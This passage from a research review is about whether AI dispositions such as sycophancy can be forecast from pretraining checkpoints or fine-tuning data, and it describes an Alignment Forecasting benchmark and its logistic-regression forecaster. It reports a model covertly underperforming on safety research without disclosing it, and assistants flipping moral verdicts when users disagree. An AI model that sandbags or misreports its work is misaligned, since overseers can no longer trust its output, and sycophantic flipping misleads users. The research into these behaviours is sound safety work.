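A gain of 1 means a perfect prediction, and a gain of 0 means the pressure pattern adds nothing to the prediction. For models at the end of pretraining, the median gain was 0.03 and the highest was 0.31. Of 405 comparisons between a pretraining checkpoint and a finished assistant, 403 had a gain below 0.10. After preference training, the gain was usually between 0.78 and 0.97.

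This is the closest thing to a test of forecasting a disposition from pretraining checkpoints, and the forecast fails. The measure is strict because it excludes anything the unpressured answers already predict. But comparing assistants that received different post-training on the same base model confirms that the pattern comes mostly from later training. Two assistants built on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged a story about someone who put peanuts in cookies for an allergic friend. When the user disagreed, the chance of changing the verdict rose from 12 to 94 percent in one and from 49 to 60 percent in the other.

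The result also depends on how much post-training a model gets, because a disposition is easier to forecast when less training separates the checkpoint from the assistant. Five versions of Olmo 3 went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, without fine-tuning on example answers. For those, the base model's pattern had a gain of 0.33 to 0.94 on a version of the measure that covers more kinds of pressure.

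Reading the network's internal activity at the end of pretraining added only between 0.07 and 0.18 to the gain for the assistants that Huang and Cai examined.

Dispositions can also grow after pretraining. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research than on matched capabilities research without disclosing it, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning.

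### Forecasting from the training data

If later data have so much influence, a forecaster could study the data instead of the checkpoint. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried this for fine-tuning in *Alignment Forecasting*. Given a model, a dataset and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy, the forecaster estimates the probability that fine-tuning will make the failure noticeably more common. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 such forecasting questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 types of failure. To determine the answers, they fine-tuned the models and gave each one 200 multiple-choice questions per type of failure.

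Their forecaster uses four signals, all available before fine-tuning:

- α, how often this type of failure appeared in earlier fine-tuning runs;
- γ, how coherently the dataset pushes a model toward this failure, as rated by a language model that works from an AI auditor's report on the data;
- B, the highest such rating across all 16 failures, which indicates how broadly the dataset encourages bad behavior;
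- b, how often the model already chooses the misaligned answer.

A logistic regression turns them into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w₀ + w₁α + w₂γ + w₃B + w₄b)))

The researchers fitted the weights w on 12 weaker models, then tested the result on the five most capable models with new datasets. The AUC was 0.801. Among language models that only read a description of the case, the best was Claude Opus 4.6, with an AUC of 0.653.

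Accuracy was 69.7 percent on a sample in which half of the cases were failures. In the full test set, about 22 percent were. If the forecaster is equally accurate on failures and non-failures, then out of 1,000 cases it would catch 153 of the 220 failures and raise 236 false alarms. About four in ten warnings would be right, nearly twice the base rate. The forecaster's Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.134. Assigning every case a 22 percent probability of failure would score 0.172, so the forecaster modestly beats that baseline.

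The regression relies almost entirely on one signal, B, the breadth of the push toward bad behavior. The model's current rate of misaligned answers, which is the signal most like a test of an early checkpoint, did worse than guessing when used alone, with an AUC of 0.410. This suggests that a model's present behavior is a poor guide to how further training will change it, though the task was to predict an increase rather than a final level.

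Chen and colleagues also used their signals to remove risky examples from ordinary chat data before fine-tuning. The resulting models often did better on the multiple-choice questions, but the benefit was unclear in long, open-ended conversations. The forecasts may not hold in such conversations either, since the benchmark defines every failure by multiple-choice answers. The study covers only fine-tuning on sets of 1,000 examples.

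The researchers list pretraining among the settings still to try. Forecasts from early checkpoints could spare developers from completing each run. Testing this would require several pretraining runs that lead to assistants with different dispositions. Tice and colleagues produced such differences by changing about 1 percent of the text. Researchers could fix a forecasting rule using checkpoints from some of these runs, apply it to new runs when they are 10 percent complete, and put every model through the same post-training. They would also have to compare the rule with a forecast based only on the planned training data, because in these experiments the developer already knows which documents each model will be trained on.
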